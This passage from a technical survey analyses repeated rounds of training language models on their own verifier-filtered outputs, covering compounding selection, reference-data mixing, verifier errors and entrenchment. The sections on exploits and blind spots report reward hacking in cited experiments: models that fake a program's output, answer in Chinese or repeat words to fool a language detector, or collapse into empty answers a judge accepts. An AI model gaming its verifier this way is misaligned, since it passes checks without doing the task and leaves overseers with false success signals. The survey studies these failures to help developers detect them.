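p_new(y) = p_old(y) · e^r(y) / (average of e^r under p_old)

and t rounds multiply the original probability of y by e^(t·r(y)), up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward counts once for every round.

The same algebra covers a verifier whose verdict is partly random, such as a language model that judges the same essay differently from one reading to the next. If it accepts y with probability s(y) and the developers keep whatever it accepts, then s(y) replaces e^r(y), and t rounds multiply the probability of y by s(y)^t. Values of s(y) between 0 and 1 therefore compound over the rounds. In the simple case of a fixed yes or no, s(y) is either 1 or 0, so raising it to the power t changes nothing.

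Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of one kind of essay and 60% of another, and that a generator starts out producing equal numbers of each. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. One round raises its share from 50% to 60%. Ten rounds multiply the odds by 58 and raise the share to 98%, even though the judge accepts most essays of the second kind.

The speed of the process depends on how much the outputs still differ. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

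(K − 1)/K · (variance of e^r) / (its highest possible value).

For very large pools, the gain is exactly the variance divided by the current average. In the essay example, the average acceptance rate starts at 0.75 with a variance of 0.0225, so the first round raises it by 0.03 to 0.78. As the 90% essays become more common, the variance shrinks and so do the gains. Once all of a generator's outputs earn the same reward, further rounds add nothing. The simple case reaches this point after one round because that round removes all the variance.

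In the long run, the variance falls to zero. If the original model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs, which keep their original proportions relative to each other. The final distance from the original model is then −ln(the original share of top-reward outputs). A strict verifier that accepted only those outputs would produce the same distribution in one round, but it would need enough candidates to find them at the start. Graded selection takes many rounds, but even if top-reward outputs are one in a million, it can approach them through outputs that are merely good.

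Ferbach and colleagues relate this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to raise its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β penalizes divergence more. In the large-pool limit, t rounds of curation give the same distribution as that method with β = 1/t. Repeating the filter therefore lowers the effective β to a tenth of its first value by round ten, without anyone having to choose β or decide to lower it.

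To test this, researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a classifier with 92% accuracy was used to select 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, almost all the output showed aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classes still became very unequal in size, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and repeated filtering amplified this small correlation. The experiments used only one modest image generator, but three independent repetitions gave similar curves.

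### Holding the drift with reference data

Adding the same reference data to every round's training set changes the outcome. This data can be human work or samples from the original model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning in its first form, for example, keeps the human-written solutions in the training set. Restarting from the original model's weights, as STaR and ReST-EM do, has no restraining effect in the idealised account, because a generator that fits its data perfectly ends up the same whatever weights it started from.

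Ferbach and colleagues prove that with λ curated samples for each reference sample, the generator never moves further than −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)) nats from the reference distribution, as long as λ is below 1/(K − 1). Choosing one candidate from K multiplies an output's probability by at most K, and only in the curated part of the data. If that part is small enough, diluting it with reference samples offsets the increase. With pools of four and one curated sample to every six reference samples, the generator stays within 0.69 nats however many rounds are run. The same bound applies to best-of-4, which also multiplies probabilities by at most four per round. Without dilution, five rounds of best-of-4 can move the generator up to 5.93 nats.

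Mixing in reference data makes the improvement smaller. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r stays above its starting value but no longer climbs to the maximum. In the essay example, if half of every training set comes from the original model, the share of 90% essays settles at about 59%, slightly below what a single round without mixing achieves. In their image experiment with the confidence reward, using two reference pictures for every curated one kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

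Yang and colleagues analyse another way of mixing in the original model. They multiply powers of three distributions (the round's winners, the current generator and the original model) and rescale the result. The loop again converges to a compromise, where the increase in KL divergence would outweigh any further gain in ranking.

Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the distance does not show that the loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that it does if the reference share is larger than (K − 1)/K, which means more than half for pools of two and more than three quarters for pools of four. The loop then approaches a single limit at a steady rate, wherever it started. For finite pools below that share, they could not determine whether the loop converges. For infinitely large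 pools, they find an explicit limit, and any positive amount of reference data is enough if the original model already gives some probability to the top-reward outputs.

They also show that without reference data, the loop's final state is unstable to small changes in the reward. All the probability ends up on whatever has the highest reward, so a slight change in the scores can move it to entirely different outputs. This matters less in projects that stop after three or ten rounds, because small differences in reward don't have time to add up. If a judge accepts one kind of essay 90% of the time and another 89%, the odds between them shift by about 1% per round, and a hundredfold shift takes about 410 rounds. Differences as large as 90% against 60% do have time to take effect in such short projects.

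### Mixed preferences

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone who picks pictures has the same taste. Two later papers drop this assumption, and their results differ because they let tastes vary in different ways.

In Zhao and colleagues' model, the reward includes a random element drawn separately for each candidate in the pool. Over many rounds, only an output's average appeal matters. Without reference data, the loop still collapses onto the outputs with the highest average appeal, and an output that a minority loves but the majority dislikes disappears.

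In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead use a single reward function to judge the whole pool for each choice, one with probability q and another otherwise. If the two functions favour clearly different outputs, and both the original model and the filter give each group enough weight, the generator converges on a mixture in which the outputs favoured by the first function have a share close to q. This happens because a reward function used for 30% of the choices fills about 30% of the next training set with the outputs it favours, even if these had become scarce in the generator's output. The result assumes very large pools, since a small pool may contain none of the scarce outputs, in which case something else is chosen.

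The experiments support the result more for balanced tastes than for unbalanced ones. On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured class variety by entropy, which is zero when every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 when all ten are equally common. Entropy was 1.10 with two equally weighted tastes and 1.69 with five, compared with 0.03 for a single taste. With two tastes weighted 30% and 70%, it was only 0.04. A clean mixture in those proportions would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority taste had lost nearly all its influence. Perhaps the two rewards overlapped too much for the theorem to apply, or the pools and the fitting were too far from ideal.

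In a test on text, GPT-2, a small language model, was retrained under two preferences about output length. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the lengths of its outputs remained. When two preferences are close together, the generator collapses onto a compromise between them, as it did in a simulation with points on a plane.

This suggests that in a loop with several automatic checks, how developers combine the checks matters as much as how many they use. A pipeline that keeps only the candidates passing every check in effect has one stricter verifier. A pipeline that ranks candidates by their average score across the checks has one reward function, and repeated ranking will push towards its maximum. Only a pipeline that reserves part of each training set for the candidates that each check scores highest works like Falahati and colleagues' mixture.

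### Strategies that carry over between problems

So far, this section has treated each problem as having its own probability distribution. But a language model has general habits, such as writing out every step, testing small cases or guessing from the form of the question, and training on one problem strengthens them on others. Selection therefore compounds over the rounds even with a plain yes-or-no verifier, which it doesn't do when the distributions are separate.

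Imagine a generator that uses method A on 10% of problems and method B on the rest, and can't tell beforehand which will work. A solves 60% of the problems on which it is tried and B solves 40%. Out of 1,000 new problems, A gets 100 and solves 60, while B gets 900 and solves 360. The generator used the methods in a ratio of 1 to 9, and the accepted solutions contain them in a ratio of 1 to 6. Training passes that ratio on to the next round, where the same thing happens again. In general,

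odds of A against B after t rounds = original odds × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)^t.

With a pass-rate ratio of 1.5, method A's share of attempts rises from 10% to 46% after five rounds and 87% after ten. The verifier only accepts or rejects each solution, but methods can pass at different rates over many problems, and these differences in pass rate compound over the rounds. The formula is Ferbach and colleagues' large-pool result with a pass rate in place of e^r, though they don't apply it to problem-solving methods.

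Selection between methods occurs even if the verifier cannot distinguish between them. Any habit that correlates with passing will spread, whether or not it causes the success. This includes exploits, which are ways of passing without doing the task. A method with a lower pass rate declines even if all of its accepted solutions are excellent.

The rule assumes that the developers keep every accepted solution. Limiting the number of solutions per problem changes how strongly the rule operates, and can also decide whether a less successful method survives. Suppose the developers sample each problem many times, so that both methods are tried on it, and then keep one accepted solution per problem, chosen at random. Let both methods solve the same 30% of the problems, A alone another 30%, and B alone 10%, which gives the same pass rates of 60% and 40%. A's share rises from 10% to 47% in a single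 round, because A supplies the only solutions to many problems. Over later rounds it levels off at 75%, because only B can solve one in seven of the solved problems. The limit therefore gives B a quota, as in the case of the mixed preferences.

These results are calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that the generator chooses methods without regard to the problem and that each method has a fixed pass rate, but a good generator will learn to some extent which problems suit which method. The better it learns this, the less the methods compete, and the closer the loop comes to fitting each problem separately.

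### Harder problems

Selection also builds up when the problems get harder as the generator improves. Suppose a level-five problem requires five different skills, and the original model has a one-in-four chance of getting each right. It would solve such a problem once in 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts. The developers start with level-one problems, which need only the first skill. Once the generator has mastered those, they move to level two, which adds the second skill, and so on. At every level, the generator solves a quarter of the new problems before training and all of them afterwards. After five rounds it has mastered level five, and its chance of solving the problems it trained on was never below one in four.

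In this case the totals add in the ordinary way, without the discrepancy that arises with ranking, because every accepted solution gains by the same factor in every round. Each round moves the generator 1.39 nats on the problems of its level. For level five, the five steps add up to 6.93 nats, which equals −ln(1/1,024). The acceptance rate is 25% at the start of every round, so a developer who watched only that number would see no trend.

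Progress to level-three problems depends both on the filter and on whether what the generator learned at level two carries over, which the mathematics of selection does not guarantee. It seems to have carried over in Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiments, where the model mastered shorter sums before longer ones.

Making the verifier stricter has the same effect as making the problem harder. If developers add new tests to a test suite after each round, some programs that used to pass will fail, and the filter will again remove programs. The acceptance rates multiply, so the nats add, as they do for the five skills.

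### What the idealisations leave out

These results describe whole probability distributions, but a real loop trains on finite samples. Suppose that 1% of a generator's solutions to a problem use an unusual but valid method. Almost three in four samples of 32 solutions will not include that method, and a generator that fitted such a sample perfectly would never produce it again. The second round of the simple case therefore changes nothing on average but still discards rare solutions by chance. Repetition can narrow a generator's output even when the verifier no longer favors some solutions over others.

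Scores also become less reliable as the number of samples, n, grows. Sessa and colleagues train towards best-of-n without drawing n candidates each time by estimating how each output ranks among the model's typical outputs. Their formula raises this estimate to the power n − 1, so when n is large, a small error in rank becomes a large error in probability. This was one of their reasons for preferring many rounds with a small n. A small n limits the error in each round, but errors in the same direction still build up across rounds.

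Training also fits the selected samples imperfectly, and some methods fit them less well than others. In summarization experiments with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on the winning samples with a method that combined it with reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread probability over everything that resembles the winners, and its outputs ranked clearly lower than those of the combined method. Since most verifier-filtered loops use ordinary fine-tuning, five rounds of best-of-4 will probably give them weaker selection than best-of-1,024. The shortfall can change from round to round, because each round starts from the model the last one produced.

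A limited network also can't change its answers to one problem without changing its answers to some others. The strategies above spread because of this, but it can also cause changes that the filter didn't select for. The formulas for a single problem don't account for these side effects.

The most basic idealisation is that an output with zero probability stays at zero, because every update described here multiplies the old probability by some factor. The loop could then only redistribute probability among outputs that the original model could already produce. This is too strict for a language model, which gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, and training on accepted solutions can raise the probability of texts that nobody has sampled. In the five-skill course, a solution that the original model would reach once in 1,024 attempts becomes routine, and with ten skills the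 figure would be about once in a million. In practice, reaching a solution depends on whether some chain of problems leads to it with a reasonable acceptance rate at every step.

Where no such chain exists, solutions have to come from outside the model. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation* defines its ideal target only for problems that the model has some chance of solving. To produce training data, it has the model continue from the start of a correct reference solution, with a fallback that keeps every example correct. Starting this way lets a loop train on problems where filtering alone would return nothing. The KL divergence from the model's own correct solutions measures how much the reference solutions have changed the data.

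## What happens to the verifier's mistakes as the rounds go on?

What happens to a false accept depends mostly on whether the verifier would make the same mistake again. A language model that judges essays may accept a weak essay once and reject it the next time, while a test suite with no test for an empty list accepts the same faulty program every time. Some verifier faults are worse still, because they let a generator pass verification on almost any problem without solving it.

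### Errors drawn afresh each time

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, with its mistakes falling at random. The odds rule for competing methods then applies to correctness, and each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution against a wrong one by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A generator that starts out correct 25% of the time reaches 60% after one round, 87% after two and 97% after three. False accepts fall from 40% of the first training set to 3% of the third because the generator produces fewer wrong solutions, even though the verifier's error rates stay the same.

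The generator improves as long as the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, but a small difference works slowly. If it accepts 50% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, the share of correct solutions takes about 29 rounds to rise from 25% to 87%, instead of two. If both pass equally often, filtering changes nothing on average, and if wrong solutions pass more often, the generator gets worse.

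Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same threshold for reinforcement learning with GRPO. If p is the generator's share of wrong answers, their equation for how it changes is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. The other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines whether errors die out or take over. While J stays above zero, noise changes the speed of learning but not its final result. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, adding artificial noise to the rewards. Accuracy on unseen problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

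Runs with a limited budget do end with lower scores when the verifier is noisy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and give the final scores from the Python experiment. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without noise. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a set of MATH problems with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts at most a delay. Longer training may not recover the loss if the developers penalise KL divergence from the starting model, because the run then settles at an equilibrium that depends on J.

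Developers who know how often their verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones can adjust the training signal to compensate, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One of their two corrections needs only the rate of false rejections, which they estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier.

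Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study when a single filtered round is enough. Their generator sorts data points into two classes and mislabels a share p of them. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. They prove that a new classifier trained on unlimited filtered data is always right if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if p is above that value. The condition amounts to a majority vote, in which correct labels have to outnumber wrong ones among those that the verifier accepts.

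For the verifier with rates of 90% and 20%, the threshold is an error rate of 82%. A generator that is wrong 75% of the time would produce a perfect successor in one round, whereas the odds rule gives one that is right 60% of the time. The results differ because Feng and colleagues' classifier has to draw one simple boundary, so it follows the majority and averages out scattered errors. The odds rule describes a generator that reproduces right and wrong answers in the same proportions as its training data. This kind of copying works better when the generator is very weak. If both start out wrong 90% of the time, the copying generator improves to 33% correct and then 69%, while the classifier learns the wrong labels in the first round.

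Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute eigenvalues, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 1%. This generator was right about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered predictions did worse than the generator, and perfect filtering nearly doubled the accuracy. When the verifier let wrong predictions through at random, the new model still beat the generator as long as no more than about half of them got through. That is more noise than the formula allows for a generator this weak, perhaps because wrong numbers are spread over many values, while wrong labels are all the same when there are only two and can form a majority.

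A verifier's skill at the task can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles and had the stronger Llama-3 choose which summaries to train on. This worked about as well as choosing at random. When Llama-2 chose among its own summaries, the retrained model improved. Once they had measured φ and ψ, the formula correctly predicted that Llama-2 would be the better filter.

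The majority condition requires *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, to exceed one half. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) changes only the filter in a loop that fine-tunes a model on its own code, and attributes the differences in outcome to precision. A verifier with low precision can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi report that using a verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% as a strict filter hurt training, but using its verdicts to weight a vote among the model's answers helped for every model and benchmark tested.

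### Errors that repeat

A consistent verifier leads to a different result. Suppose a generator solves a problem correctly 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong solution 5% of the time. The verifier accepts both and rejects the generator's other attempts, which are all wrong. After one round of idealised filtering, the generator gives the correct solution 80% of the time and the accepted wrong one 20% of the time, and further rounds change nothing.

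The loop has made the generator much better, but it has also made one error four times as common. This is *entrenchment*, the persistence or growth of a verifier's mistake in the generator because accepted mistakes become training data. The *blind-spot rate*, the share of the generator's wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, was 6% before training (5 out of 80) and is 100% afterwards. The verifier hasn't changed, but filtering has removed the errors it could detect and left only those it can't. A blind-spot rate measured before the first round can therefore greatly underestimate the rate in later rounds.

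Accidental errors also belong here if they are fixed in advance. A typing mistake in an answer key may arise at random, but it stays the same in every round. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced reference answers with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score over five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The kind of correction that Cai and colleagues propose failed in this experiment even when it was given the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

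Repeated errors do not always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two sets of tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs, always on the same tasks. The stricter set has roughly a hundred tests per task. Gupta and Joshi trained a model five times with each set. They report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on unseen tasks by only 0.20, and that the amount of falsely rewarded code didn't grow over 800 training steps. On inspection, only about half of the programs counted as false accepts were actually wrong. The most likely reason for the lack of growth is that each weak test suite misses a mistake specific to its own task, so the model can't exploit them all with one general habit.

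*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of a consistently biased verifier over many rounds of linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of coefficients from noisy data. The verifier uses its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier filters it, and a new model is fitted to what remains.

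Suppose, in a simplified case, that the model generates a single number whose true value is 5. The verifier accepts anything within a certain distance of 6, and the generator starts with values scattered around 3. The filter removes more low values than high ones, so the next generator is centred a little higher. Over further rounds, the centre climbs past 5 and settles at 6. The error falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 1, so stopping at the right moment would give a better model than running the loop to the end. A generator that started at 4.5 would end up further from the true value than it began.

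The filter pulls the generator's estimate toward the verifier's answer in every round, because the generator always scatters its output around its estimate and the filter cuts some of it. Yi and colleagues prove that the distance between the estimate and the verifier's answer shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if each round uses more data than the last. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the estimate converges to.

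One round of self-training helps if the noise the verifier removes outweighs the bias it adds, but over many rounds only the bias matters. An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth, a slightly biased one brings early gains that level off or partly reverse, and a strongly biased one leaves the model worse than it started.

The experiments broadly support this. Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 images, then ran 40 rounds in which a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the output for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the distance between generated and real images fell quickly and then levelled off at 21.2 on a standard scale, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving sooner or got worse. In a second test, a small language model improved at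 summarising news for several of 15 rounds and then held steady. The verifier in that test compared each summary with a human-written one, so the result provides little evidence about biased verifiers.

Sampling noise can also make models improve and then deteriorate, so a reversal does not prove that the verifier is biased. *Spend Wisely* (2025) finds this pattern in models trained on a constant amount of filtered data per round, and finds that models do better when the amount grows from round to round.

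### Exploits that pass more often than honest work

An exploit that works on many problems competes with honest methods, and under the odds rule, whichever passes the verifier more often becomes more common. Suppose a generator uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts, the exploit passes 95% of the time without ever solving the problem, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Each round then multiplies the exploit's odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17.

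| Round | Exploit's share of attempts | Exploit's share of accepted outputs | Acceptance rate | Attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 9.2% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 24.3% | 36.0% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 50.4% | 45.8% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 76.3% | 62.8% | 14.9% |

By the fourth round, half of the training set consists of outputs that use the exploit. The acceptance rate doubles between the first and fifth rounds while the real success rate halves, but in the first two or three rounds the numbers look like ordinary slow progress.

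These figures assume that honest attempts always pass 30% of the time, but training normally raises that rate. If it is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% in the four rounds, the exploit reaches 12% of the accepted outputs instead of 50%. The exploit's share stops growing once honest attempts pass 95% of the time, and shrinks only if they pass more often. Even then it shrinks slowly. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time in round five and 99% from then on, the exploit needs about 64 more rounds to get back to 1%. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly honest attempts improve in the early rounds compared with how quickly the exploit spreads. The exploit also slows that improvement, because every exploit in the training set takes the place of an honest solution that the generator could have learned from.

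Keeping only a few solutions per problem can make the exploit spread faster. Assume that honest attempts always solve 30% of the problems and never solve the rest. The developers draw 32 candidates per problem and keep one accepted solution at random. On about a quarter of the problems that honest work can't solve, at least one exploit passes, and it becomes that problem's only training example. The exploit then makes up 39% of the first training set, compared with 3% if there were no limit. Keeping up to ten solutions per problem lowers the share to about 7.5%. The limit thus helps preserve an exploit in the same way that it helps preserve a valid but less successful method.

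The best controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which, like filtering, rewards wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors delayed learning. A fault that rejected correct answers in a common format also delayed it, until the models learned to avoid the format. A harsher fault rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words.

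False accepts did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", a model that would have reached 85.6% accuracy with a perfect verifier ended at 0.6%. It had learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up the program's output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could open with that word and still solve the problem. Once every output passes, the verifier no longer favours correct answers over wrong ones.

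The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome of training. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that range, so the verifier accepted errors in only one direction. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the outcome was worse. A one-sided tolerance pulls the model away from the truth, much like the off-centre verifier in Yi and colleagues' theory.

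They repeated the experiment with many triggers, each three word pieces long, and found that two things mattered: how often the model already produced the trigger, and whether outputs containing it tended to be correct. Common triggers that went with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare triggers that went with wrong answers faded away, although the verifier accepted every output that contained them. Under the odds rule, they should have grown from any starting share above zero. But each run drew only 128,000 outputs, so a very rare trigger may never have come up, and the model was also getting better at solving sums honestly and moving away from unusual behaviour. Luck also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which ten runs against the same judge differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

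### Blind spots in language-model verifiers

It is hard to tell how large blind spots are in practice, because measuring one requires a way to check answers independently of the verifier. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the verifier. They studied a cascade, which saves money by having a small model answer first and a larger one check the answer. If the checker accepts the answer, the user gets it; otherwise, a stronger model called the teacher supplies a replacement.

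With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the fixed verifier and Qwen2.5 models as generators, the blind-spot rate on GSM8K rose from 0.12 for the smallest generator, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.55 for one with 14 billion. Differences between the models from 7 billion to 32 billion were within the margin of error. Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Part of the rise could also come from grading errors, since a strong model's few "wrong" answers may include correct ones that were marked wrong because of a faulty answer key or comparison. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. A higher blind-spot rate also doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach users, because it is a share of wrong answers only, and stronger models give fewer of those.

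Stronger verifiers had much smaller blind spots. On hard MATH problems, the blind-spot rate for a 7-billion-parameter generator fell from 0.42 with gpt-4o-mini to between 0.05 and 0.09 with two stronger models. One of these, gpt-4.1, rejected 46% of the answers although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones. In a cascade, these mistaken rejections add cost, because every rejection means paying for the teacher.

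Rajput and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter generator on the teacher's answers to the problems it had failed. The error rate in the answers users received stayed near 3% throughout when measured by the verifier, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured by the answer key. Without training, the error rate measured by the answer key stayed near 13%.

This is strong evidence that a verifier can't reveal its own blind spot, but it isn't evidence of entrenchment. The loop trained on the teacher's corrections rather than the generator's accepted answers, and it never improved the generator. Every teacher tested made the small models worse, and continued training on the hardest problems eventually broke their output format. The training result also comes from a single run, so the path from 14% to 32% could differ in another, though a gap that large between the two measures is unlikely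 to be chance.

### The conjectured floor

To explain the gap, Rajput and colleagues divide the generator's errors into those the verifier detects and those it misses. If q₀ is the original error rate and β₀ the original blind-spot rate, the undetected errors make up q₀β₀ of all answers. Corrections reach only the detected errors, so Rajput and colleagues conjecture that the rate of errors reaching users can't fall much below q₀β₀ unless learning from detected errors also fixes undetected ones.

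This floor applies to a cascade, where the teacher's answers replace the rejected ones. A generator trained only on its own accepted outputs can end up with a higher error rate. In the example with one accepted wrong solution, q₀β₀ is 5%, but the loop ended with an error rate of 20%. In the idealised case, the final error rate of such a loop is q₀β₀ divided by the original acceptance rate.

Since no real model improved, Rajput and colleagues tested the floor only in a simulation. A simple classifier sorts points into ten classes. The verifier accepts any answer the classifier gives in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs, and checks answers elsewhere with its own strong classifier. The teacher is always right. The error rates below were measured after eight rounds and averaged over 20 repetitions.

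| Type of loop | Generator's own error | Error reaching users |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no training | 0.438 | 0.334 |
| Self-training: corrections plus accepted outputs | 0.356 | 0.296 |
| Corrective: corrections only | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Perfect verifier, corrections only | 0.283 | 0 |
| Perfect verifier, training on all items | 0.248 | 0 |

The frozen loop is exactly at q₀β₀, as it must be. Both loops that trained with the flawed verifier ended below it. In the corrective loop, about 83 undetected errors disappeared for every 100 detected errors that training removed, because what the classifier learned in one region carried over to the other. Self-training did worse than corrections alone, so recycling accepted mistakes did some harm. But it still reduced the error, from 0.334 to 0.296 for users and from 0.438 to 0.356 for the generator. Entrenchment slowed the improvement without reversing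 it, which is evidence against any claim that entrenchment must dominate.

That reassurance is limited, because the self-training loop also received the teacher's correct answer to every rejected item, which STaR without hints and ReST-EM do not receive. The simulated blind region also stays fixed, whereas a generator that learns new behaviour can move into a real verifier's blind spot.

The zeros in the last column are for the whole cascade, not the generator alone. A perfect verifier catches every mistake and the teacher replaces it, but the generator on its own is still wrong about a quarter of the time. In the loops that train only on corrections, the generator's own error was just 0.021 higher with the flawed verifier than with the perfect one. Most of the harm to users came directly from mistakes the verifier missed, and little came from the effect of those mistakes on training.

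Rajput and colleagues tried two remedies in the simulation. The first used four verifiers with independent blind regions and rejected an answer if any one of them rejected it. This cut the corrective loop's error from 0.25 to 0.14 but required four checks per answer. The second checked a random 40% of items against the truth and trained on the mistakes found. This lowered the error only to 0.22, because many of the checked items were ones the verifier already judged well.

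Independent blind regions are easier to arrange in a simulation than in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, make such similar mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes. If so, adding more judges of the same kind would help much less than it does in the simulation.

Occasional use of a perfect verifier also gave mixed results in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. When one training step in ten used a perfect verifier, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step, and in most cases the models still produced the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both verifiers.

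## What have repeated rounds done to language models that reason and write code?

In experiments that measured every round, accuracy usually rose most in the first, more slowly over the next two or three, and then levelled off or fell. The reported drops in accuracy have mostly been modest when the verifier was an answer key or a test suite. Some runs that used the model's own most common answer instead of an answer key lost all the accuracy they had gained.

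### Gains with answer keys and tests

Singh and colleagues trained the largest PaLM 2 model for three rounds of ReST-EM on the MATH problems, with the answer key as verifier. It solved 41.0% of problems outside the training set after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Most of the 6.34-point total gain they reported came in the first round, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly.

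The second round of training on the APPS programming tasks, where the verifier is a set of tests, lowered accuracy on unseen APPS tasks and on HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH. The gains from training on MATH did carry over to other mathematics. The model improved on GSM8K and beat every other model in the comparison except GPT-4 on a Hungarian school-leaving exam, which the researchers graded by hand.

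Extra rounds seem to help in a way that extra samples don't. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem scored 40.3%, lower than two or three ordinary rounds. The difference is small and may partly be luck. In another test by the same researchers, a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, and repeating the runs would have cost too much.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran the loop for longer on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first round used human-written solutions for training. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem, and an answer key or test suite was used to identify the correct ones. Accuracy levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B rose from 41.6% after the first round to 53.9% at its best, and the stronger LLaMA-3-8B rose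 from 66.4% to 69.1%. On MBPP's short Python tasks, LLaMA-3-8B gained only 0.6 points. The best round was chosen by its score on the test problems, which slightly overstates the gains.

Wu and colleagues also tried training on pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. This worked better than training on correct answers only for models that were already right most of the time. Mistral-7B, which got 63% of its GSM8K samples right at the start, reached 71.0% with pairs and 68.9% with correct answers only. LLaMA-2-7B started at 40% and reached 48.5% with pairs and 53.9% with correct answers only.

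Newer results look similar. In Chaudhry's 2026 counting experiment, the second and third rounds together added only about three points. Liu, Qi and colleagues studied a coding loop in which the model writes both the tasks and the solutions (*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, 2026). They conclude that such loops often plateau quickly because they produce more data without giving the next round more to learn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that training past this stage amounts to a model imitating itself. It also cites a 2026 study of reinforcement learning on code in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, and stopping early recovered only part of the loss.

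### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A model can score well against an answer key despite bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, running five rounds of expert iteration and keeping the best. For each finished model, human annotators read solutions with correct final answers to 200 problems and marked the first major mistake in each solution, if any.

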